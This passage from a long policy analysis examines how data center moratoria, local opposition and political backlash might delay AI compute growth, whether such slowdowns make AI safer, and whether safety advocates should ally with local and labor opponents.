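The share x counts only capacity that isn't built elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national halt partly because developers respond to local opposition by moving to nearby districts with weaker protections. One project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line. Economist Allison Schrager's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* calls government control over data centers largely an illusion for the same reason. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about AI risk but thinks most complaints about data centers are mistaken, expects state-level opposition mostly to change where companies build.

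The table shows the delay from a one-year ban when capacity doubles every year:

| Share of additions planned in places with a ban | None of it moves | Half of it moves | Nine-tenths of it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 3 days | 13 hours |
| 10% | 27 days | 13 days | 3 days |
| 41% | 121 days | 57 days | 11 days |

The 2% row roughly matches New York, whose halt has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of the 50 or so that SemiAnalysis thinks the industry may add in 2027.

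The 41% row is close to the worst case for developers after the November elections. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) uses a project tracker from the market intelligence company Cleanview. It counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause, and they hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the US total. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) lists Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico among the states where new governors campaigned on a halt, and New York and Oregon among those that already have one.

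The actual delay would probably be well under 121 days. Developers have announced about 387 gigawatts in total, which would take more than seven years to build at the pace SemiAnalysis expects for 2027. Much of that capacity will never be built, and pausing those projects would cause no delay. Thomas also points out that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction are less exposed, because the governors' pledges are about new projects.

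Pauses could last longer than their supporters intend, though. Most of the candidates promised to halt construction only until new rules were ready. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa will need the Republican-controlled state Senate to pass those rules.

Relocation also gets harder as more states act at once. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argued in August 2026 that bans in states like New York hardly mattered to AI progress as long as Texas took the projects, and that the Texas pause changed this. Texas has 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than a fifth of the national total. Projects refused by a single state can move to any of the other 49, but if nine states refuse them, including Texas, the rest may not have enough spare power. The net loss could therefore grow faster than the number of states with bans.

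### Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Masley cites a much smaller figure from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who estimates that a state that banned data centers for a year would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. Masley does not mention any other assumptions behind the estimate.

If the world's compute doubles every year, Narayanan's figure of a 5 to 10 hour delay corresponds to losing only about 0.08 to 0.16% of a year's additions. An average state would have 2% of American additions, or about 1.5% of the world's if the United States keeps its share of roughly three-quarters. Losing that would cause a delay of about four days. Narayanan may have had in mind a state with much less construction than average, or a weaker link between compute and AI progress.

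Texas alone has more than a fifth of the planned capacity, so most states must have less than 2%. An estimate for a typical state therefore shouldn't be applied to Texas. If Texas's share of the capacity added each year matches its share of announced projects, a one-year ban there would delay the world's capacity by about seven weeks, not counting projects that would move elsewhere.

### What better algorithms make up for

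Researchers can still get more out of the chips they have during a construction ban. Compute adjusted for these gains, or "effective compute", is a better guide to what AI can do than raw compute.

If physical compute normally grows at rate g and algorithms improve at rate a throughout a ban, the delay in effective compute is the delay in physical compute multiplied by g/(g + a). Korinek and McKelvey assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If physical compute doubles every year, the fraction is then about 39%. A complete one-year halt would set effective compute back by less than five months, and a 27-day delay would become about 10 days. The four-day delay for an average state would become about a day and a half, which is still several times Narayanan's figure.

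This calculation understates the delay if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms. Epoch AI argues that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments, and so fewer discoveries. In the extreme case, where algorithms stopped improving whenever compute stopped growing, the delay from a one-year halt would be back to a full year. The actual delay would probably fall somewhere between the two estimates. Compute will matter more as AI takes over research, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments.

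### Why capacity has fallen short of plans

Many data centers are behind schedule, but opposition so far seems to be a smaller cause than shortages of power and equipment. In February 2026, the data company Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be delayed (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Axios mentions power constraints, scarce grid equipment and community opposition, but doesn't say how much each contributed to the delays.

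No state had imposed a moratorium by February, so statewide halts can't explain the delays up to then, though local opposition could explain some of them. In August, when New York's halt was in force, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) still found that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were. Builders also compete for electricians and other skilled workers, but the effects of that shortage are hard to separate from those of the other constraints.

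These causes overlap, so any division would be rough. Offices that answer to the governor often issue the air permits for on-site gas plants, and Thomas expects some of the new governors to delay or block the permits. If that stopped a data center, the power shortage would appear to be the cause. In other cases, a developer with no power supply or customer withdraws a project and local opponents take the credit.

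Total American data center capacity has kept growing at a record pace. It has fallen short of what developers announced, but there is no good evidence that opposition has noticeably lowered the total.

Opposition could have a larger effect through investors. Two days after the November elections, the S&P 500 fell more than 4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, which Stock and Thornton attribute to expectations of tighter regulation. If investors stop funding the buildout for that reason, companies will have to cancel data centers even where nobody objects.

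MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think the crash had more to do with overinvestment than with the election. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17% soon afterwards. The election may have set off a fall that doubts about this spending had already made likely.

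If companies have planned more data centers than the market can support, opposition hurts them less than it appears to. MacCarthy and Klaus give the example of an industry that can support 100 new data centers but plans 1,000. Opponents could block 900 of them without removing any capacity that would have made money. But demand for AI is hard to forecast, and if it grows faster than Gartner expects, some of those 900 would have been useful.

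### How takeoff models treat political delay

Most economic models of takeoff describe what AI could do to growth if nothing stopped it. Political delay is usually outside the equations.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, the 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in world output. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century. Regulation is one of nine objections they consider, and they accept that it could prevent explosive growth. But they think this would generally require lasting global coordination, and perhaps control over many scattered developers, both of which become harder as training gets cheaper.

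Their condition applies to preventing explosive growth, which is much harder than delaying it. A country with three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters could delay it for a long time without anyone else's agreement.

One of their models also shows why making AI more expensive is a weak way to slow it. In this model, the economy invests part of its output in building AI systems that do the work of people. Growth passes 30% a year if

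c ≤ s<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute and electricity for an AI system that can replace one worker cost about $15,000, which requires the economy to save and invest at least 20% of its output. If opposition doubled that cost, the required share would rise to about 32%, which is high for a Western country but not for China. Paying a data center's neighbors 2.4% of its cost would barely change the required share.

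A cap on data center construction would be much more effective, because growth in this model depends on adding AI workers without limit. If companies couldn't build more data centers, the number of AI workers would grow only through better chips and algorithms, however cheap each worker was.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe in *The Industrial Explosion* how growth in the physical economy could speed up. They expect AI-directed human work to give way to robot factories that build more robots, and later to very small machines that build things much faster than large ones. They acknowledge that regulation could slow the spread of AI-directed work in practice and that people may choose not to go further, but they don't factor either possibility into their estimates of speed.

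Scenario writers can assume away political delay. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments set up special economic zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape. This assumption may be a fair guess about what governments would do, but the scenario's speed depends on it.

Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying delay. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. If compute kept growing at its earlier pace, one company would have a trillion dollars' worth of it around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

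These lead times mostly reflect engineering, and permit delays could add to them. Epoch AI predicted from mid-2025 figures that compute growth would soon slow, but the largest companies were still raising their spending rapidly in the third quarter of 2026.

| Work | What it estimates | How it treats delays in construction |
|---|---|---|
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | Growth once AI can replace workers | Regulation is a separate objection, outside the equations |
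| Davidson and Hadshar | How fast robots could multiply | Regulation and human choice are caveats |
| *AI 2027* | A story of takeoff year by year | Special zones remove most of them |
| GATE, an economic model of AI automation | Investment in AI and its effect on output | Not explicitly modeled, according to Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI on lead times | Growth of a company's compute | A parameter of about one year per tenfold increase |

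Most forecasts of a very fast takeoff assume from the start that politics will not slow it, so they provide little evidence about whether it could.

### Which stages depend on new construction

Construction limits would affect AI research on existing chips the least. Masley notes that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knows of no case of opponents blocking one. A company short of compute could also move chips from serving customers to research. Masley therefore expects restrictions to make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most advanced models keep improving.

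MacCarthy and Klaus, by contrast, think scarce compute would end the race to train ever larger models, because each company would know that its rivals couldn't easily overtake it by building more. Companies would then use their chips for inference, which brings in the revenue.

Which of them is right probably depends on what the companies and their investors believe. A company that expects AI to automate its own research soon has reason to give research priority in using its chips, even if customers leave. A company whose investors want profits next year would do what MacCarthy and Klaus expect. A long shortage would make it harder to keep putting research first, because the company would be giving up the revenue that pays for its next data center.

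Deploying AI throughout the economy needs far more compute than training a single model, so construction limits would affect deployment more than training. But compute may not be what limits deployment at first. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Its example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

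If organizations take years to adapt to AI, losing a few weeks of compute would hardly change when most people feel its effects. A hospital that needs five years to reorganize its work would finish at about the same time whether a data center opened in May or June. Early figures fit this view. MacCarthy and Klaus report a Bank of England finding that AI had added only 0.1–0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

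The argument is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can reorganize its laboratory without waiting for hospitals or courts. Slow institutions could therefore delay AI's effects on society without delaying an intelligence explosion. Kapoor and colleagues think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't want to preserve every obstacle. They want to use the time to reform institutions, for example by making drug testing faster.

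In an industrial explosion, resistance would take different forms at different stages. Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. AI would use wearable cameras and microphones to instruct workers in real time, and it would run firms better. Many people who had lost office jobs would move into manual work. Much of this could happen in existing buildings, so zoning boards would have little say over it. Unions and workplace laws would matter more, since workers could refuse to wear the cameras.

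Robot factories depend on construction at every step. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that if robots built robots, their number could at first double in about a year, and that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

Permit delays that hardly matter at the start could later become the main limit on growth. Suppose each round of new factories doubles capacity, but takes 6 months to permit and then 12 months to build. Capacity then doubles every 18 months. If better technology cuts the building time to one month, capacity would double every seven months and grow about 3.3-fold in a year. Without the wait for permits, it would double every month and grow about 4,000-fold.

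Companies could avoid much of this delay by getting permits for many sites in advance, or by building in places that don't require them. Governments would also have far more reason to abolish a permit that reduced growth this much than one that held up a data center for half a year. But Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to supply the intelligence explosion with energy and chips, so if the permits survived, their limit on factories would eventually slow AI research as well as robot production.

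## Whether a slowdown forced by backlash is safer or more chaotic

A slowdown in AI development could give researchers and governments time to make AI safer. But voters angry about electricity bills, noise or lost jobs may want a different halt from the one a safety researcher would design. A badly designed halt could leave AI harder to control than before.

### How a forced slowdown could make AI safer

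Researchers don't yet know how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and legislatures often take years to write laws, so extra time could help both. Critics of pauses reply that safety researchers learn mainly by studying new models. That is a strong objection to a ban on training but a weaker one to a halt on construction, since companies could still train new models on the chips they already had.

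A halt would also leave companies with fewer chips at what may be the most dangerous moment. If AI could do its own research by then, a company with half the chips could run about half as many AI researchers, so an intelligence explosion would probably unfold more slowly and people would have longer to notice that something was going wrong.

Opponents' power to delay construction also gives the public something to bargain with. Towns have so far used it mostly to get noise limits and financial guarantees, so any bargain over model safety would probably have to come from Congress or a large state.

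Large campuses are also easy to find. Leicht opposes pauses in *Press Play To Continue*, but supporters of pauses can use the essay's point that advanced AI needs so much infrastructure that governments can keep track of the few organizations able to build it. Inspectors can use satellite images to identify which buildings to visit, though the images can't show what a model is doing.

### How it could make AI more dangerous

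AI companies could move to places with weaker rules. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, gives this example in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* and expects an American halt to have the same result.

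AI development could also continue in secret. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online discussion from after the Hugging Face break-in, an Anima Labs contributor who goes by "antra" argues that a country usually has to reveal a powerful weapon to benefit from it, whereas AI is useful even in secret. Antra thinks the threat of regulation would scatter untracked chips through a black market, and that someone would break any ban on training within three or four years, though that figure is an informal guess. Secret training would be hard while the best models need campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts, but it would get easier as algorithms improved.

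A shortage of chips could, as Masley expects, hurt the public more than it slows research. Suppose a company plans to use 30 units of compute for research and 70 for customers. If a halt leaves it with only 50, it can keep all 30 for research and give customers the other 20, so public use would fall by 71%. Outsiders would know less about what the best models can do, because fewer people would be using them.

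Halts can also change with elections. New York's halt is an executive order, which a later governor could revoke. Developers who expect the rules to tighten have reason to start as many projects as they can beforehand, and those who expect the rules to loosen have reason to wait. This could cause bursts of construction, which are harder to plan for than steady growth.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is unused potential that builds up during a halt and makes AI capability jump when the halt ends. Leicht thinks there is little of it now, because researchers made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as the available hardware allowed. Progress has therefore had to wait for new chips and buildings, which in principle gives people time to deal with each new risk. A halt could reduce that time by letting an overhang build up.

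The size of the jump depends on what the halt stops. Suppose computing capacity normally doubles every year, and the performance of the chips that a building can power doubles every two and a half years. After a three-year halt:

| What the halt stops | What companies could do soon after it ends |
|---|---|
| Training larger models, while construction continues | Train a model with 8 times as much compute as before |
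| Construction, but not new chips in old buildings | Very little, because they would have installed better chips all along |
| Construction and new chips in old buildings | Get about 2.3 times as much compute by replacing old chips |

Overhang is therefore a strong objection to pausing training but a fairly weak one to pausing construction. In the last row, companies would fit about 14 months of normal growth into the time it took to replace their chips, if chipmakers could supply enough. But they would still be far short of the eightfold growth they would have had without a halt. The jump would be more dangerous if AI could do its own research by then, because each new chip would speed up that research.

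### Attacks and threats

Some opposition to AI turned violent in April 2026. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a proposed data center in the city. He and his eight-year-old son were at home but not hurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

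Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 4 a.m., setting a gate on fire. Police say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that nobody was injured. A 20-year-old from Texas faces a state attempted murder charge and federal charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. He is presumed innocent. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

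The apparent motives differed, since the Indianapolis note was about data centers and the man accused in San Francisco had written about human extinction. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. But Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center, which studies political violence, says online threats against AI infrastructure and the people involved in it have risen since early 2024. According to the Miami Herald, she says the threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects.

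These attacks show that backlash can be dangerous, but they aren't evidence about the effects of a slowdown, since AI development wasn't slowing when they happened. A halt might calm some people by giving them a legal victory, but it might also encourage an attacker who believed that violence had caused it.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. Congress has not passed it, and they would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. The bill is still a useful test case because it combines local complaints about data centers with fears about AI itself and tries to keep the buildout from moving abroad. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the purpose as giving democracy "a chance to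 catch up".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide, including sites already under construction. It covers every site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very dense server racks, regardless of their purpose. Purser objects that this would cover ordinary cloud computing, since AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025.

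The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met all of these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- New data centers create union jobs.

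One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Some of these conditions, such as preventing all job displacement, may be impossible to meet in full, so the halt could last indefinitely. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a new majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. Companies could then resume construction everywhere at once.

The export clause would ban sales of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Almost certainly no country has such laws, so at first the ban would apply to allies as well as to China. The ban is a serious answer to the objection that AI would simply move abroad. China makes few advanced AI chips, and American export rules already cover many chips made elsewhere with American technology, so a foreign buildout would probably be slow for several years. Purser accepts that the United States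 has this leverage but thinks it is eroding, because long-lasting export controls push other countries to develop their own chips. She also objects to using the leverage to impose American labor and environmental priorities on other countries.

The clause could create a different problem. If companies couldn't install new chips in American data centers or export them, chipmakers would have to cut production or stockpile chips. A stockpile would add to the overhang.

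The bill's largest gap is companies' internal use of AI. Companies could keep running their existing data centers as they liked. The government would review only products they planned to release, so a company could train a model, never release it, and use it to speed up its own research without federal approval. The Energy Department could inspect data centers, but the required reports cover matters such as water, noise and wages, not which models companies are training.

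### Leicht's objection and the replies

In an essay published six days after the announcement, Leicht argues that a pause could pass only with support from people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction. Most of these groups have more political power than AI safety advocates, so the safety advocates would probably lose what they care about most in negotiations, such as the export ban or limits on internal use. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty takes much longer than a domestic bill. The United States would therefore stop alone, and money, talent and chips would gather elsewhere. He thinks even a treaty could fail if a single country stayed out.

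He also thinks AI's present course is better than people had reason to expect. Several private companies are competing for the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then develop independent audits, and use the results to design narrower laws.

Supporters of a pause reply that its purpose is to buy time, not to restart AI development and hope for a better result. They think overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI does its own research. They expect national security officials to oppose a halt by the United States alone, which would lead the president to veto it or seek an international agreement. They add that the bill already has an export clause. They also ask what Leicht would do if an audit found that only a global pause could make AI safe enough.

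Leicht has answered that a pause would badly hurt AI companies and their investors, and that others would then look for ways to build advanced AI with less compute, which governments would find harder to track. He also doubts that a movement strong enough to pass a moratorium would be too weak to stop officials from delaying it for treaty talks.

Events since March partly support each side. New York's halt is much as Leicht feared, because it applies to one state and doesn't cover chip exports or internal use. But a state could hardly have done more, so the halt is weak evidence about what Congress would pass. Leicht also argued that moderates would not offer a milder version of the pause, but the bipartisan SAFE AI Act comes close to one. It would let the government limit the inputs to advanced models.

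The dispute depends a lot on how dangerous the present course is. Someone who thinks this course will probably end in extinction can accept a badly designed halt, while someone who thinks it is going fairly well has more to lose from one. Pressures other than a moratorium may also slow AI. Leicht had earlier described very fast AI progress as partly self-regulating in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, because greater speed brings more strain inside companies, harder choices about compute and more public backlash.

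### If resistance dissolves

The end of resistance could also be dangerous if a state brought it about by overriding people's objections. Those people might have no way to stop the next project, whereas people who came to support AI because it benefited them could still object to it.

Local permits are one of the few checks on AI companies that don't depend on the companies' goodwill. Hearings can reveal how much power and water a site will use, and lawsuits can force developers to hand over documents. West Virginia's law took away counties' authority to inspect data centers as well as to refuse them. If other states did the same, residents would have fewer ways to find out what companies were building near them.

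Public anger also gives lawmakers a reason to resist the industry's lobbyists. Leicht counts competition for customers and staff as another check on AI companies. But that check would weaken if a company used its best models mostly for its own research, or if AI replaced employees who might otherwise quit or report wrongdoing.

Governments could escape some checks too. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, June 2026) reported on a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. Police had reason to look for threats after the April attacks, but watching lawful critics may discourage people from speaking. Police had arrested at least 37 people at data center protests in 2026, most of whom had acted peacefully, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026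 so far* (2026). In August, Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reported that some councils had also stopped taking public comments. Violence by a few opponents can therefore give officials a reason to shut out the peaceful majority.

A country that made it impossible to refuse construction might also regret it in an emergency. If officials learned that a new kind of model was dangerous, they might need the authority to halt a site or cut off its electricity. It would be hard to restore that authority quickly over companies that had become central to the economy.

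### What would make a halt safer

| Feature | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New York's order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Building and upgrading AI data centers nationwide | New environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more |
| Timing | From the day it became law | From July 2026 |
| International reach | Chip export ban | None |
| Internal use of AI | No limits | No limits |
| How it ends | New laws that meet the conditions and expressly end it | Expires after a year |

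A slowdown's scope should match the danger. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* notes that OpenAI paused training when it became worried about a model after the Hugging Face break-in. A construction halt would have done nothing about that model. Size thresholds can also backfire. A developer could avoid New York's threshold by splitting a gigawatt among 21 sites of about 48 megawatts each, which would give inspectors more places to check.

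To slow an intelligence explosion much, a construction halt has to come before AI starts to automate research. After that point, only limits on how companies use their existing chips would have much effect. Limits on companies' internal use of AI are therefore probably the most important part of a slowdown for safety, and the part that angry residents have least reason to demand.

An international agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Inspections are most practical while advanced AI still needs large data centers, which is a reason to negotiate early. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that rivals normally keep cooperating because they expect to deal with each other again, and that this breaks down if the race to superintelligence has an end, because the winner might never be punished for breaking the agreement. But this assumes that the winner could control what it built. If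 leaders expected to lose control of it, they would have much less reason to cheat.

The end of a halt needs as much planning as its start. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* observes that governments and scientists have lifted some moratoriums quickly, while others have turned into indefinite bans. Scientists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 agreed on safety conditions for resuming them the next year. In Groton, Connecticut, a one-year halt on data centers led to a ban on larger ones, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Singapore resumed data center approvals gradually, first awarding about 80 megawatts to operators that met efficiency standards. A government could end a national halt in a similar way, approving a limited amount of new capacity at a time and requiring safety tests before approving more. That would reduce the overhang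 and let officials stop again if the tests went badly.

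## Whether AI safety advocates should join local and labor opponents

Many more Americans turn out against data centers than against dangerous AI models. About 200 people came to the largest AI safety protest in US history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a planning meeting about a single data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. AI safety advocates, who mainly want to prevent catastrophes such as human extinction, therefore have a reason to seek allies among data center opponents and unions, but disagree about whether these allies would help them get the laws they want.

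### What the possible partners want

Residents near a proposed site usually want the developer to go away. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. The developer later withdrew, which gave those residents what they asked for without affecting AI.

In June 2026, over 520 organizations, including the environmental groups Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium on the largest data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They wrote mostly about pollution, water and electricity prices, but also mentioned lost jobs. Some ratepayer advocates, such as Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition, support a moratorium to give lawmakers time to write rules.

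Unions are divided because the buildout employs construction workers, while many other workers fear what AI will do to their jobs. The national federation of building trades unions is one of the most vocal supporters of data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that unions have negotiated labor agreements for projects such as the Stargate campus in Michigan and worked against Maine's moratorium. The AAUP, which represents university professors, supports the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. In June, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, tried to satisfy both sides. Its delegates acknowledged that AI threatens workers but said "responsible data center growth" is possible with union labor.

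AI companies are also looking for allies. In September, some of them formed a group with unions to work with governments on data center standards, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank back the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

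Populists on the left and right both distrust AI companies but want different remedies. On the left, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control over AI. Humans First, a conservative group, opposes a national moratorium and wants communities to be free to refuse projects. Some safety advocates also doubt that nationalists would accept the agreement with China that a lasting pause might require.

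### What joint efforts have achieved

The broadest coalitions have mostly produced statements. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Signers included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In March 2026, the institute helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 34 principles repeat this demand and add others, such as legal liability for developers. Bannon signed again, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. None of the principles mentions data centers, which may have made it easier for such different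 groups to sign.

Unions and safety groups have also agreed on a narrower demand. In the spring, more than 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO and the Future of Life Institute, sent Congress a letter asking it to focus AI legislation on workers and to let states go further than any federal law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The major AI bills in Congress by December would all let states do that, though the letter was probably not the main reason.

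Humans First is the most direct test of an alliance between safety advocates and data center opponents. The Center for AI Safety helped start it with a loan, and it launched in March with separate left and right wings, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol, led the right wing. The group became purely conservative in April, with Kremer as chair, after critics attacked its links to effective altruism, a movement that many in the AI industry consider left-wing. The left wing began to form a separate group, and its leader, Alexander McCoy, has since left.

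The change did not end the attacks. Humans First turned to data centers and planned protests in at least 13 places for July 18, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that by August, conservative outlets were disavowing the group and critics were accusing it of being a fake grassroots group aligned with the left. Spitfire News criticized it from the left, objecting that one of the group's organizers had praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whom the site accuses of wanting to limit what young people can read about LGBTQ people.

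The protesters seem to have been genuine. More than 30 people joined a Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in pouring rain. They had varied politics, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name. Humans First also did not drop AI safety entirely. According to The New Republic, in May it had signed a letter with Bannon thanking Trump for considering an order to vet dangerous models before release.

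### The case for an alliance

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates have relied too long on experts who talk to politicians in private. It cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. If the poll is right, politicians gain little from acting on that concern alone. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that organized groups will shape it. The law would then leave out the concerns of safety advocates who stay out of politics.

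John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, wants advocates to approach people through worries they already have, such as their children or a nearby data center. He told Transformer that they have to take "side roads to get to the destination". But nobody has shown that many people approached this way come to care about extinction. A resident who joins a campaign over noise may never take an interest in how companies train their models.

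Some union organizers want a broad alliance for their own reasons. Stephen Lerner, who has organized workers for about 50 years, argues in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that unions grow when they belong to a larger movement. He thinks data centers may hurt even the construction unions. Union membership among American construction workers has fallen from about 80% at the end of the Second World War to 11% now. Lerner says that building Washington's Metro in the 1970s and 1980s drew union workers away from ordinary projects, and nonunion workers took over that work. He expects data centers to have the same effect. But the jobs are available now and the harm he predicts would come later, so construction unions are unlikely to turn against data centers soon.

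### The case against

Masley is unsure whether the backlash helps or harms AI safety overall, but sees several ways it could do harm. Voters may think a candidate who would ban data centers is tougher on AI than one who would regulate dangerous models. A politician could then back a data center moratorium and take credit for acting on AI without regulating the models. If a lawmaker later proposed rules for models, voters might consider a second AI bill unnecessary.

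Events so far don't show this happening. New York has both a safety law for advanced models and a halt on large data centers, and members of Congress introduced their strongest AI bills just after an election in which data centers were a prominent issue. But New York passed its safety law before the halt, and the summer's accidents gave Congress a separate reason to act. Neither case shows what politicians will do once a moratorium has satisfied their voters.

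Masley also thinks false claims about data centers would damage safety advocates' credibility. Advocates already ask people to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they need to get simple facts right. One false claim is that data centers have raised electricity bills by 267%. That number is the increase in the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had closed, but politicians have repeated it as if it applied to household bills. Claims about water are more common. Understanding AI agrees with Masley that data centers use little water compared with farms or factories, although a large site can still strain a small local supply.

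False beliefs can also make people less worried about powerful AI. Masley finds that people who think each chatbot question wastes a lot of water often conclude that the technology is useless, so they don't consider what it may become able to do. But *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes safety advocates for answering worried residents with corrections, arguing that people hate being told what to think. Advocates could avoid both problems by neither repeating false claims nor campaigning to correct them.

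In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to mass movements more generally. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but the best safety policy changes as the technology does. If activists had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would now be out of date. Supporters also can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht therefore expects causes with clearer goals to take over the movement.

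He also thinks that organized campaigns make public support less convincing, and that the Senate rejected preemption in 2025 partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Humans First's later troubles fit his view, since its critics focused on who had funded it.

A data center campaign could also associate AI safety with the left. Some advocates who share Senator Sanders's fear of superintelligence worry that the industry's allies will use his moratorium to dismiss all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) support local debate about data centers but fear that it draws attention away from the wealth and political influence of AI companies.

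### What polls show about opponents' motives

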